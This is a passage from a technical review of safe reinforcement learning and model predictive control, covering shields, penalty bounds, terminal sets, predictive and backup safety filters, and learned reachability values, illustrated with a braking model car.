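Researchers in reinforcement learning also check a finite number of steps ahead, often with a "shield" that blocks some of the agent's actions. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) normally permits an action only if some continuation keeps the probability of a violation over the next h steps below a threshold. It does not count risk the agent has already taken, so the agent can still reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then permits every action whose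 chance of staying safe is within a set tolerance of the best available, so the agent can always act, but the probability of a violation is no longer kept below the threshold.

### A penalty large enough to be felt in advance

An agent that maximises long-term reward can also avoid doomed states without an explicit check, if the penalty for a violation is large enough. Thomas and colleagues work out how large it must be. They assume there is a number H* such that every sequence of actions from any doomed state reaches a violation within H* steps.

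For the model car at speeds up to 10 m/s, H* is 10. A car at 5.45 m that brakes fully hits the wall at the tenth step, and no car at these speeds that is bound to crash can delay it longer. In general, H* exists exactly when the sets of states with a passing plan stop shrinking, and the smallest H* is Grüne's n₀. The assumption therefore fails for the doubling number.

Thomas and colleagues treat a violation as permanent. Once it occurs, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives a reward of −C at every later step. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the discount factor is γ.

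Suppose an action leads to a violation within H* steps. At best, the agent collects r_max for H* steps and −C for ever after, which is worth

[r_max × (1 − γ^H*) − C × γ^H*] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, and so is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is better in every case if the second amount exceeds the first. Cancelling the common factor and solving for C gives

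C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

(H* counts steps from the doomed state, and the action that leads there takes a step of its own. Strictly, then, the exponent should be H* + 1.)

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 when H* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100, and 151 when it is 500. The agent receives this penalty at every step after the violation, so even when H* is 10 the discounted total is about 11, compared with a maximum of 100 from a reward of 1 at every step. The required penalty grows exponentially with H* because discounting shrinks distant penalties. A penalty of 1 that is 500 steps away counts for less than 0.007 in the present decision.

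A penalty above the bound guarantees that an optimal policy, starting from a safe state, always takes safe actions, but the agent needs the true dynamics to find that policy. Thomas and colleagues extend the result to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states rather than one. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent can compute a lower bound on each action's value by assuming the worst state in the set at every step. Whenever some action's lower bound reaches r_min / (1 − γ), the action with the highest lower bound is safe. Far from the agent's data, the sets have to be large, and there may be no action whose lower bound reaches this threshold.

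Thomas and colleagues' practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses them to simulate short trajectories of H steps from states the agent has visited. It then learns values from the average of the networks' predictions, so the safety theorem doesn't cover this version. They found that using the worst prediction worked less well, probably because it made the agent too cautious to explore.

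They tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The reward was for moving forward. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head, and it ended the episode. The comparison included the same algorithm with C set to zero, a version with a bonus for every step without a violation, and four methods that learn without a model of the dynamics:

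- Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger.
- Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the weight of a risk constraint during training.
- SQRL does the same and also rejects actions that it estimates to be too risky.
- RCPO subtracts estimated risk from the reward.

Thomas and colleagues ran each method five times per task and plotted return against cumulative violations. They report that SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the four model-free methods "with a fraction of the violations", though they show the counts as curves rather than totals. The version with no penalty learned about as quickly as SMBPO but violated the constraint more often. Raising the penalty C by hand reduced violations substantially but slowed learning.

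This evidence on horizon length is thin, because only H = 5 and H = 10 were tested. H = 10 did slightly better and was used throughout. H also doesn't strictly limit the agent's foresight. The learned value function passes a penalty back from each state to the ones before it, so a violation can lower the value of an action taken more than H steps earlier.

### When the cost of a plan keeps it safe

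The least-effort planner coasted into a doomed state because coasting took no effort. Control engineers more often want to bring a system to a target state and keep it there, so they penalize a plan for every step it spends away from the target. With this penalty, a planner that checks only the plain constraint can be safe even if its plans aren't required to end in a state from which the system can stay safe.

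Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014) prove this in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*. Their main assumption is that, from any state in a small neighbourhood of the target, the controller can reach the target at a total cost of at most a fixed multiple of the cost of a single step.

Suppose the best plan from the present state has a total cost of at most C, and each step outside the neighbourhood has a cost of at least M. Then the plan can have at most C/M steps outside, so a longer plan has to enter the neighbourhood. The full proof builds on this count by showing that costs along an optimal plan shrink geometrically, and therefore that the plan's last state is also in the neighbourhood. The controller can always continue from there, so the problem has a solution at the next step. The horizon this proof requires grows roughly like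 (C/M) × ln C.

The result for linear systems assumes that the target can be stabilised, that the constraints are convex and bounded with the target strictly inside them, and that the cost is a positive definite quadratic function. For any closed set strictly inside the recoverable set, there is then a horizon long enough for the controller to satisfy the constraints for ever and approach the target from every state in that set. A similar theorem covers nonlinear systems, but its sets must also avoid exceptional points near which the cost of reaching the target grows without limit.

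The horizon results must exclude the boundary of the recoverable set. In the doubling example, a controller at exactly 1 can stay safe by subtracting 1 at every step, but can never get closer to a target at 0, so the total cost is infinite. Esterhuizen, Worthmann and Streif (2020), in *Recursive feasibility of continuous-time model predictive control without stabilising constraints*, give a continuous-time version of this example and extend the results to continuous-time systems. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, a shorter paper by Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, corrects an earlier theorem by other researchers that had allowed boundary points.

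A horizon that is too short can also stall a system without endangering it. Suppose the planner for the doubling number x minimises the total of x² plus the squared action over the steps it plans. If it plans only two steps, the second action is zero, because it affects only a later state that the total leaves out. The first action u then minimises u² + (2x + u)², which gives u = −x. The next state is 2x − x = x, so the number never changes. With three steps, the best first action is −1.5x, clipped to the limits of ±1, and the number shrinks towards zero from every start strictly between −1 and 1.

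Boccia and colleagues computed the shortest horizon that works for a system with two state variables. The second variable doubles at each step, as in the example above, and the two control inputs share a limited budget. The boundary is where the second variable equals 1.

| Second variable | Gap to 1 | Shortest horizon that works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 7 |
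| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 13 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 16 |

Even if the controller applies all its available control to the second variable, the gap only doubles at each step, so it takes a little over three steps to grow tenfold. This fits the increase of three steps per row at the bottom of the table. Boccia and colleagues also derive a general estimate of the required horizon, which grows like 1/distance × ln(1/distance) as the starting states approach the boundary. This is a safe upper estimate but a poor guide to this system. For a start a thousand times closer to the boundary, it gives a horizon more than a thousand times longer, while the horizon actually required rose from 7 to 16.

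Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, remark that one such general result comes with "typically very large horizon bounds". They instead plan N ordinary steps followed by a tail of M steps, and multiply the tail's costs by a weight λ so that the end of the plan counts more.

Their proof uses a region around the target in which the unweighted tail costs at most β. Outside it, every step costs at least d. They show that if an optimal plan is outside the region after its first N steps, it was outside at every earlier step too. Such a plan costs more than N × d + λ × β in total. Any optimal plan that costs no more than this must therefore be inside the region when the tail begins, even without a constraint that forces it to be. Increasing λ enlarges the set of states for which the guarantee holds, and a large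 enough λ includes any given state from which the controller can reach the region in N steps. The tail must still be long enough for the planner to work near the target, so a larger λ replaces only part of the horizon.

None of these results covers the least-effort car, whose running cost is zero at any speed. It is safe with eleven steps because it can stop within ten.

### Longer plans use worse predictions

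Every horizon calculation for the car so far has assumed that the model predicts the next state exactly. Boccia and colleagues make the same assumption and say that handling disturbances would need further conditions. With a learned model, errors accumulate over a longer horizon because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Thomas and colleagues therefore want H to exceed the unknown H*, but not by much.

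Suppose the model overestimates the car's braking by 5 per cent, at 10.5 m/s² instead of 10. Under full braking, it overestimates the remaining distance to the wall by 0.05 m after 5 steps, 0.225 m after 10 and 0.95 m after 20. A planner with this model and an eleven-step horizon accepts a car travelling at 10 m/s when it is 5.3 m from the wall, although the car actually needs 5.5 m to stop. A five-step planner makes a much smaller prediction error but does not detect the danger. Here an engineer can keep the longer horizon and add a few tenths of a metre of clearance to allow for the model's error.

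This remedy is more limited for unstable systems. In the doubling example, an error of 0.001 in the starting value grows after ten steps to more than 1, half the width of the recoverable set. But a start at 1.001 takes ten steps to violate the constraint. To recognise that this start cannot avoid a violation, a planner would have to measure it to within 0.001.

Sensor range also limits how far ahead a controller can look. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) certifies safety over a finite horizon for robots that know only the surroundings they currently perceive, because a longer horizon would require strong assumptions about what lies beyond. A plan that passes on the current map may have no successor once the map changes. The paper compares this with the common practice of leaving out any special condition on a plan's end, which, according to the paper, often works very well. But if the model car's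 sensors reach only 5 m and it is moving at 10 m/s, it may first detect a wall when it can no longer avoid hitting it, however many steps ahead it plans.

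## Can a known safe ending replace a long horizon?

Errors accumulate over a long plan, so making short plans safe would help. A planner can do this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. The plan then has to cover only the next few steps, because a known controller can keep the system safe once it is in the terminal set.

Apart from this requirement, model predictive control works as before. Grüne's *Nominal Model Predictive Control* traces the method to a 1963 paper by Propoi. The method had little impact until the 1970s, when computers became fast enough to run it in chemical plants. The simplest terminal set is a single state in which the system can rest. For the model car, we can use all the states in which it is stopped and has not passed the wall.

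### Why the next plan always exists

Suppose the planner has found actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that take the system from s₀ through s₁, s₂, … to sₙ, which is in the terminal set. The controller applies a₀, and the system moves to s₁. The remaining actions a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ still lead from s₁ to sₙ without a violation, but there are only n − 1 of them. Since the terminal set is controlled invariant, some action b at sₙ keeps the system in the set. The sequence a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, b is therefore a valid plan of n actions from s₁. The same argument applies at every later step, so a valid plan always exists.

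For example, a car is 2.0 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s. Each plan covers five steps and must end with the car at rest. Braking fully for all five steps stops the car 0.5 m short of the wall. After the first step, the car is 1.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and a new five-step plan can consist of four steps of full braking and one step at rest.

This plan only has to exist, and the controller may follow any other plan that passes. The argument holds for any objective, so it also covers a planner that brakes as late as possible. In the previous section, such a planner chose a ten-step plan that coasted from 6.4 m and reached the wall still moving at 1 m/s. That final state is doomed, so no terminal set contains it. If plans may end in any recoverable state, the planner must brake in the first step at 1 m/s² or more, the minimum that keeps the car recoverable.

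With a terminal set, lengthening the horizon can add states to those with a passing plan but can no longer remove any, because the planner can extend any passing plan by the action b. Every state with a passing plan is recoverable, however short the horizon.

Requiring a known safe ending helps even with the doubling number, where checking the plain constraint over a finite number of steps is never enough to rule out every doomed state. If plans must end between −0.5 and 0.5, a three-step planner can find a plan from 94 per cent of the recoverable set and accepts no doomed state. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the terminal set can be small and simple because planning enlarges the region from which the system is safe.

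### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the system actually reaches s₁. Suppose the car is 1.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s and must brake fully to avoid hitting it. The plan predicts 1.0 m and 4 m/s after one step. If the brakes deliver 9.5 m/s² during that step instead of 10, the car arrives at 4.05 m/s and needs 1.025 m to stop, so no safe plan exists. Extra clearance can cover such errors if the engineer knows a bound on them.

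The solver must also find a plan in time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) notes that solving nonlinear problems during operation can take a lot of computation or fail without warning. Following the proof, the controller can store the last plan and, if the solver returns nothing, apply the next stored action and add b at the end.

Finally, the constraints must not change in a way that invalidates the old plan. If a robot discovers a new obstacle, its planned ending may no longer be safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* therefore calls for a check at every map update, or an extra margin. If nothing in the surroundings moves, a robot can avoid the problem by planning to stop within the area it has already seen to be free. With sensors that reach 5 m, the model car can then cruise at up to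 8.6 m/s, because at that speed it coasts 0.86 m in one step and needs another 4.14 m to stop.

### The trade between horizon and terminal set

If the car's plans must end at rest, a five-step planner has no plan for speeds above 5 m/s, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead, because each step of braking removes at most 1 m/s. At 5 m/s the car would have to start braking at once, so the fastest speed it can hold is 4 m/s, which leaves four steps for braking after one step of coasting.

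The table shows how a larger terminal set shortens the horizon. Plans in the first row must end at rest, while those in the other rows can end in any recoverable state up to the given speed.

| Highest speed at the end of a plan | Steps needed to have a plan at 10 m/s | Steps needed to cruise at 10 m/s | Steps needed to cruise at 30 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m/s | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| 5 m/s | 5 | 6 | 26 |
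| 10 m/s | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Any speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row needs the same horizons as a planner without a terminal set, so requiring plans to end at rest does not shorten the horizon needed. It does change what happens when the horizon is too short. The five-step planner in the previous section hit the wall at about 5.3 m/s, whereas a five-step planner whose plans must end at rest only drives slowly.

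If plans must end in the recoverable set but may end anywhere in it, a one-step horizon is enough at any speed. Stanford's lecture slides prove that a one-step planner with a controlled invariant terminal set has persistent feasibility whatever its objective. But computing the recoverable set means solving the infinite-horizon problem in advance.

### The predictive safety filter

The same idea can protect a system from a controller that does not account for safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a predictive safety filter for learning algorithms. At each step, the algorithm proposes an action, and the filter searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints for N steps and ends in a terminal set. Among such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal and applies that action.

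If the filter finds no N-step plan, it tries again with N − 1 steps. With an exact model this must succeed, because the rest of the previous plan is a solution. If the N-step problem fails again at the next time step, the filter shortens the horizon to N − 2, and so on. After N failures in a row, the state is in the terminal set, where a known controller takes over. Once an N-step plan exists again, the filter returns to normal operation.

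The earlier proof implies that this should never be necessary, but Wabersich and Zeilinger need it because they allow terminal sets that are not invariant. They require only that the known controller, when started anywhere in the set, satisfies the constraints forever, even if the state leaves the set. In their test, a simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180° without going past 185° or below −60°. The terminal set contained angles within 30° of the bottom and speeds of at most 30 degrees per second, and the known controller applied no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still moving outwards leaves this set immediately, so extending the old plan by one action would not always work.

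With the filter and a 20-step horizon, the learning algorithm brought the pendulum upright after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, without violating any constraints. The same algorithm violated constraints when it ran without the filter. The filter changed fewer actions as the model improved.

To allow for model error, the filter tightens the limits more for later steps of a plan. As a share of each limit, the reduction at step i is

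ε × (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ)

where ε reflects the size of the error at each step, and ρ, a number below 1, reflects how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. The test used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. The limits therefore shrink by 2 per cent one step ahead, 20 per cent ten steps ahead and 38 per cent twenty steps ahead. At 58 steps nothing would be left, so with an imperfect model a short plan also leaves the system more room to move.

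Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the filter tolerates some model error for every choice of ε, but the theorem doesn't give a practical value for how much. They chose the settings for the pendulum by running simulations, so the absence of violations is good evidence for the method but not a proof for this pendulum. Their later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), warns that minor deviations from the assumed model can make the filter fail. It adds a second planning problem with relaxed constraints, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

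### Sampling plans instead of optimising them

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) replaces the optimiser with random sampling, which also works when the constraint function has jumps or corners. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action and samples many sequences of further actions from there. In the single-robot test, every sampled sequence ends with the robot at rest, so the horizon must be longer than the time the robot needs to stop. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter accepts the proposed action and stores the safest sequence. If none is safe, it applies the next action of the stored sequence and adds "stay stopped" at the end, as in the proof.

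Sampling can miss a safe sequence, and the filter then intervenes unnecessarily. With 757 samples, Park and colleagues can say with near certainty that whenever the filter intervenes, a further sample would have had at most a 10 per cent chance of being safe. They checked this by drawing 100,000 extra samples at each state where the filter had intervened, and at most 0.4 per cent were safe. But the guarantee depends on where the filter samples. A rival method that concentrated its samples around one route satisfied the same bound, but it intervened at 5,730 positions on a test grid instead of 4,672. In one run it also left the robot in deadlock.

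Park and colleagues then tested the filter on simulated vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights. A neural network, trained to get the vehicles across quickly, proposed their accelerations. Each row of the table covers 100 cases not in the training data.

| Vehicles | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases in which the filter intervened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
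| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

The vehicles could travel at up to 10 m/s and brake at only 1.5 m/s², so stopping from top speed takes 67 steps of 0.1 s, which is the horizon Park and colleagues used. Zero collisions in 100 cases is a strong result, although it is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The filter also intervened in at least 23 of the five-vehicle cases that would have ended without a collision anyway.

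### Checking one fallback

A controller can avoid searching for a plan altogether if it has a backup policy, a fixed fallback such as full braking. It then only has to simulate what would happen if the fallback took over after the proposed action. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, built a filter of this kind:

1. Predict the next state under the learned policy.
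2. From there, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without a violation, apply the learned policy's action. Otherwise apply the backup policy's action.

If the backup policy can save the system now, it can also save it at the next step, because either the check has just confirmed this or the system has moved one step along the backup policy's safe path. The filter can also stop a check that takes too long and treat it as failed, because the backup action is still safe. However, running the simulation at every step can require a lot of computation. In a version with a learned model, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports that these checks take most of the training time.

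The choice of backup policy determines how early the filter intervenes. If the backup policy is full braking, the filter lets the model car coast at 10 m/s for another step when it is at least 6.5 m from the wall. If the backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², the minimum distance is 11.5 m. Full braking is the best possible backup policy in front of a wall, so a filter that uses it accepts exactly the actions that keep the car recoverable.

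Backup barrier functions use the fallback more gradually. They take the worst constraint value along the simulated backup path as the barrier function, and otherwise work like the barrier filters described earlier. The filter may never apply the backup action, but having it available guarantees that a safe choice exists. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) describe this guarantee as the method's main attraction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses the method on an F-16 test jet because control limits make it hard to construct an invariant set directly.

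Both methods require the fallback to work if it starts almost immediately, which can rule out a safe course of action. Suppose a robot is crossing a corridor and its fallback is to return to a shelter. Halfway across, it may be too far from the shelter to get back before an obstacle arrives, but close enough to the goal to reach safety there. Gatekeeper, a method by Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, also checks whether the fallback would work if the robot followed the proposed policy for longer first. It accepts the proposed policy if any of these switching times works, and picks the latest one that does. Model predictive shielding is the special case that tests only a switch after one step.

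### Do cautious endings make a system slow?

The most common objection to these methods is that a system that must always be able to stop or return to shelter will get little done. Bastani's experiment shows that this can happen. A cart had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Bastani compared the full filter with a version that had no recovery policy, and so could never leave the states where it could already balance the pole. Both were safe in all 100 random runs, but the restricted version hardly moved the cart. The full filter moved it much further, though not as far as the learned policy did on its own.

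The learned policy was also safe in this test, so the filter's only visible effect was to slow it down. The benefit appeared when Bastani extended the runs from 200 steps, the length used in training, to 1,000. The learned policy was then safe almost none of the time, while the filter still prevented every violation. (The calculations used a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply.)

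*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the three backup methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to travel down a corridor that a faster obstacle repeatedly swept from wall to wall. The only shelter was a single side pocket. In the second, a car drove in a clear highway lane beside a lane with a moving obstacle, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials.

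| Method | Corridor: proposed action kept | Corridor: goal reached | Highway: proposed action kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the corridor, the first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With Gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then continued. On the highway, the other methods made the car change lanes unnecessarily. Gatekeeper took about 11 ms per step in the corridor, or 1.3 ms when the computer tested the switching times in parallel.

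These are only two scenarios, both well suited to showing the advantage of a later switch, and one of the comparison's authors helped develop gatekeeper. In the corridor, gatekeeper's search relied on predictions up to 22 seconds ahead, with 10 for the proposed policy and 12 for the fallback. Gatekeeper reduces unnecessary caution by looking further ahead, so it needs a model that stays accurate for that long. Kim and colleagues note that with a short search horizon it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

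A larger terminal set addresses the same problem without a longer plan. Chen and colleagues compared the sets produced by backup policies with those from standard methods, including Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and found that a good backup policy gives a set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. For linear systems, Wafo Wembe and Saoud suggest computing one suitable trajectory in advance and using the invariant set around it as the terminal set, so that the planner doesn't have to do the difficult non-convex calculation.

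Neither option is enough for a robot that constantly encounters new surroundings. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, computing the recoverable set for a new map takes seconds even for simple robots, but the planner needs it within milliseconds. The dissertation's method trains a neural network to estimate the set from the robot's observations, then uses the estimate as the terminal set. In simulations and on real robots, the method prevented collisions more reliably than planners that checked only distance at the end of the plan. The advantage was greatest at short horizons, as expected from the car's table.

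A learned set lacks the guarantee of an exact one, because the proof needs a set that is truly invariant. *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025) rules out the worst errors through the design of the network. The network estimates only how much to subtract from the measured distance to allow for the robot's motion. This amount cannot be negative, so no error can make a state inside an obstacle count as safe. But the network can still subtract too little. For the model car at 10 m/s, the correct amount is 5.5 m. If the network estimates 4.9 m, the planner will accept a plan that ends 5.0 m from the wall, too close for the car to stop.

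## Can an agent learn which states are recoverable?

Computing the recoverable set on a grid requires a model of the dynamics and rarely works beyond six state variables. An agent can instead estimate the safety value from transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and whether the constraint held. Ganai and colleagues list methods that do this with lidar readings or camera images as input.

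### How a warning spreads backwards

Suppose the agent has recorded the car braking fully from 5.0 m at 10 m/s and hitting the wall at the eighth step. The agent's initial estimate of the safety value equals h everywhere, so it is negative in every recorded state except the last. The agent then applies the equation for the safety value, V(s) = max{h(s), minₐ V(next)}, to each transition. The first pass makes the estimate positive one step before the collision, because the next state is a violation. The second pass does the same for the state before that, and after eight passes the estimate is positive at the starting state.

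Taking the minimum over actions keeps the agent from labeling too many states as doomed. If a car coasts from 5.5 m at 10 m/s and crashes, an agent with only that record will label the starting state doomed. The agent will remove the label once it has a record of a car that braked fully from the same state and stopped in time.

Real states almost never repeat exactly, so a neural network stores the estimates and extends them to similar states. The network usually estimates a value for each pair of state and action, which lets the agent compare actions without a model of the environment.

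### The discounted safety value

As an earlier section showed, the exact equation has false solutions, such as a large constant. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed them by adding a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), minₐ V(next)}

Repeated updates converge because each round brings any two estimates closer together. If two estimates differ by at most D at any state, their minimums over actions also differ by at most D, and taking the maximum with h does not increase this difference. Multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γD, and the first term adds no difference because it is the same for both. There is therefore only one solution, and every starting estimate approaches it. With γ = 0.99, the error halves about every 69 rounds. The false constant solution is no longer a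 solution. At a state with h = −5, one round lowers an estimate of 10 to 9.85, and later rounds continue to lower it.

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had used a different discounted equation, V(s) = max{h(s), γ minₐ V(next)}, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. According to Ganai and colleagues, the update of Fisac and colleagues contracts faster. Fisac and colleagues used their update to train controllers for a simulated lunar lander and an 18-dimensional running robot.

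### Doomed, but too far ahead

Discounting changes the answer as well as the speed of convergence. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable violation, where it is +1. The value at the violation is 1, and one step earlier it is −0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.98. In general the update gives V(s) + 1 = γ × (V(next) + 1), so k steps before the violation

V = 2γᵏ − 1

With γ = 0.99, this first becomes negative at k = 69, so the agent wrongly labels a state safe if an unavoidable violation is 69 or more steps away. The error starts at 7 steps with γ = 0.9 and at 693 steps with γ = 0.999.

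Discounting alone never makes a recoverable state look unrecoverable. From a recoverable state, some policy keeps h at or below zero forever, so the update only combines numbers that are at most zero.

For the model car, h is minus the distance, and the discounted boundary is the stopping distance with the metres covered in each step t multiplied by γᵗ.

| Speed (m/s) | Needed to stop (m) | Boundary, γ = 0.9 (m) | Boundary, γ = 0.99 (m) | Boundary, γ = 0.999 (m) |
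| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.72 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 10.88 | 19.53 | 20.85 |
| 30 | 46.5 | 19.24 | 41.88 | 46.01 |

(These figures assume that h keeps rising after the car passes the wall. If training ends each run at the collision, the final value of h is smaller and the bias is larger.)

Raising γ reduces the bias but slows learning. At γ = 0.999, the error takes about 693 rounds to halve. Another option is to label violations 1 and all other states 0, which gives V = γᵏ for a doomed state k steps before a violation and zero for a recoverable state. Exact values would therefore distinguish the two. But with γ = 0.99, the value 500 steps before a violation is only 0.0066, and a small error in the network can hide it.

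*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the exact meaning of the sign. It adds up a running cost along the path and proves that this sum is negative exactly on the strict backward reachable tube. The paper also measures the error of the learned values against a numerical solution on a standard benchmark. If the formulation discounts faraway violations, they still produce small values, so the remaining difficulty is training a network accurate enough to get the sign right.

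### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

A policy that only minimises the safety value is as cautious as possible even where there is no danger. Yu and colleagues wanted a single policy that also earns reward. From recoverable starting states, their method maximises expected reward while keeping the policy's own safety value at or below zero. From unrecoverable ones, where no policy can meet that condition, it minimises the worst violation.

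The agent doesn't know in advance which states are which. Yu and colleagues therefore train a further network to output a multiplier λ(s), which sets how much safety counts at each state. The policy minimises

−(reward value) + λ(s) × (safety value)

The multiplier rises while the safety value is positive and falls while it is negative. At a recoverable state, it can stabilize once the policy is safe there. At an unrecoverable state, it keeps rising until it reaches a fixed cap, and by then reward hardly matters. The value networks learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Yu and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy satisfies the condition. They also prove that if the starting states cover the whole recoverable set, any policy that meets the condition keeps the agent safe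 from every state in that set. The safety network uses the discounted update, so it has the bias described above.

Their first test was a point whose position and velocity both had to stay between −5 and 5, with acceleration limited to 0.5. At position 4, for example, the point can be moving outwards at no more than 1 and still stop in time. The learned boundary closely matched a numerical solution, while a planner with barrier constraints kept a smaller set of states.

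In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended above and below its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5 m. Over five training runs, the new method learned to fly without violations and tracked the permitted part of the circle closely. With a barrier function, the quadrotor also stayed safe but only moved horizontally. With a safety index, it flew above the upper limit. Two other methods, one that limits total cost and one that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, earned more reward but violated the constraint.

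The third set of tests used simulated robots that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with inputs of 76 or 112 numbers. Yu and colleagues report, using curves, that their method had the fewest violations of those compared, with similar or better reward. They chose the parameters of the barrier function and safety index by hand, so the comparison depends partly on how well those choices suited the tasks.

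They warn that the policy is safe only after training has converged. During training it explores the edge of the recoverable set, which causes more violations early on. Yang and colleagues' learned braking policy also became safe only late in training.

### Feasible policy iteration

Waiting for a multiplier to settle is slow and can make training swing between reward and safety. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by treating states differently according to what the current policy can already do. Each round has three steps:

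1. Estimate the reward value of the current policy.
2. Find its feasible region, the states from which this policy satisfies the constraint for ever.
3. Improve the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the highest reward value among those that keep the next state in the region. Outside it, choose the action that most reduces the predicted violation.

One way to measure the predicted violation is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy violates the constraint. This equals the discounted safety value with labels 0 and 1.

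Suppose the model car's first policy always brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, its feasible region begins 10.5 m from the wall. From 8 m the policy crashes, so the improvement step picks the action that delays the crash longest. Full braking does this, although weaker braking may tie because N is a whole number. If ties go to harder braking, the new policy brakes fully for three steps, which brings the car to 5.3 m and 7 m/s. This state is inside the old region because braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in 5.25 m. After one round, the feasible region at 10 m/s begins at 5.5 m, which is the shortest distance any policy can achieve.

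The larger region also lets the agent earn more reward. A car at 11 m and 10 m/s must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more in the first round to stay in the old region, but it may coast in the next round.

For a finite, deterministic system with exact calculations, Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible region never shrinks and that reward values inside it never fall. They also prove that the error in the predicted violation shrinks by at least the factor γ in each round, and that the region reaches the full recoverable set.

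A neural network's predicted violation is never exactly zero, so their practical version counts a state as feasible if the prediction is below 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, that includes states doomed to a violation 230 or more steps away. They argue that the approximation is valid if avoiding a violation for a limited number of steps is enough to avoid it for ever. Thomas and colleagues similarly assume that every doomed state leads to a violation within H* steps.

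The experiments tested the method on four grid worlds, four control problems and four robot navigation tasks. On the control problems, the trained policies started from a grid of states that a long-horizon planner could keep safe. The table gives the percentage of these starts that led to a violation, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Following a car | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
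| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| SAC with a hand-made barrier | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner that ignores the constraint | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

(SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation makes small policy updates under an approximate limit on cost.)

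Feasible policy iteration was the only learning method with no violations on all four problems. Its reward was close to the planner's on three of them and somewhat lower on lane keeping. Judging by the percentages, the grids were probably small, with perhaps 15 to 24 starting states each, so they could easily have missed a narrow strip of doomed states that the policy treated as safe. On the navigation tasks, violations were close to zero but not absent. Feasible policy iteration was not compared with the method of Yu and colleagues.

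### Learning from records alone

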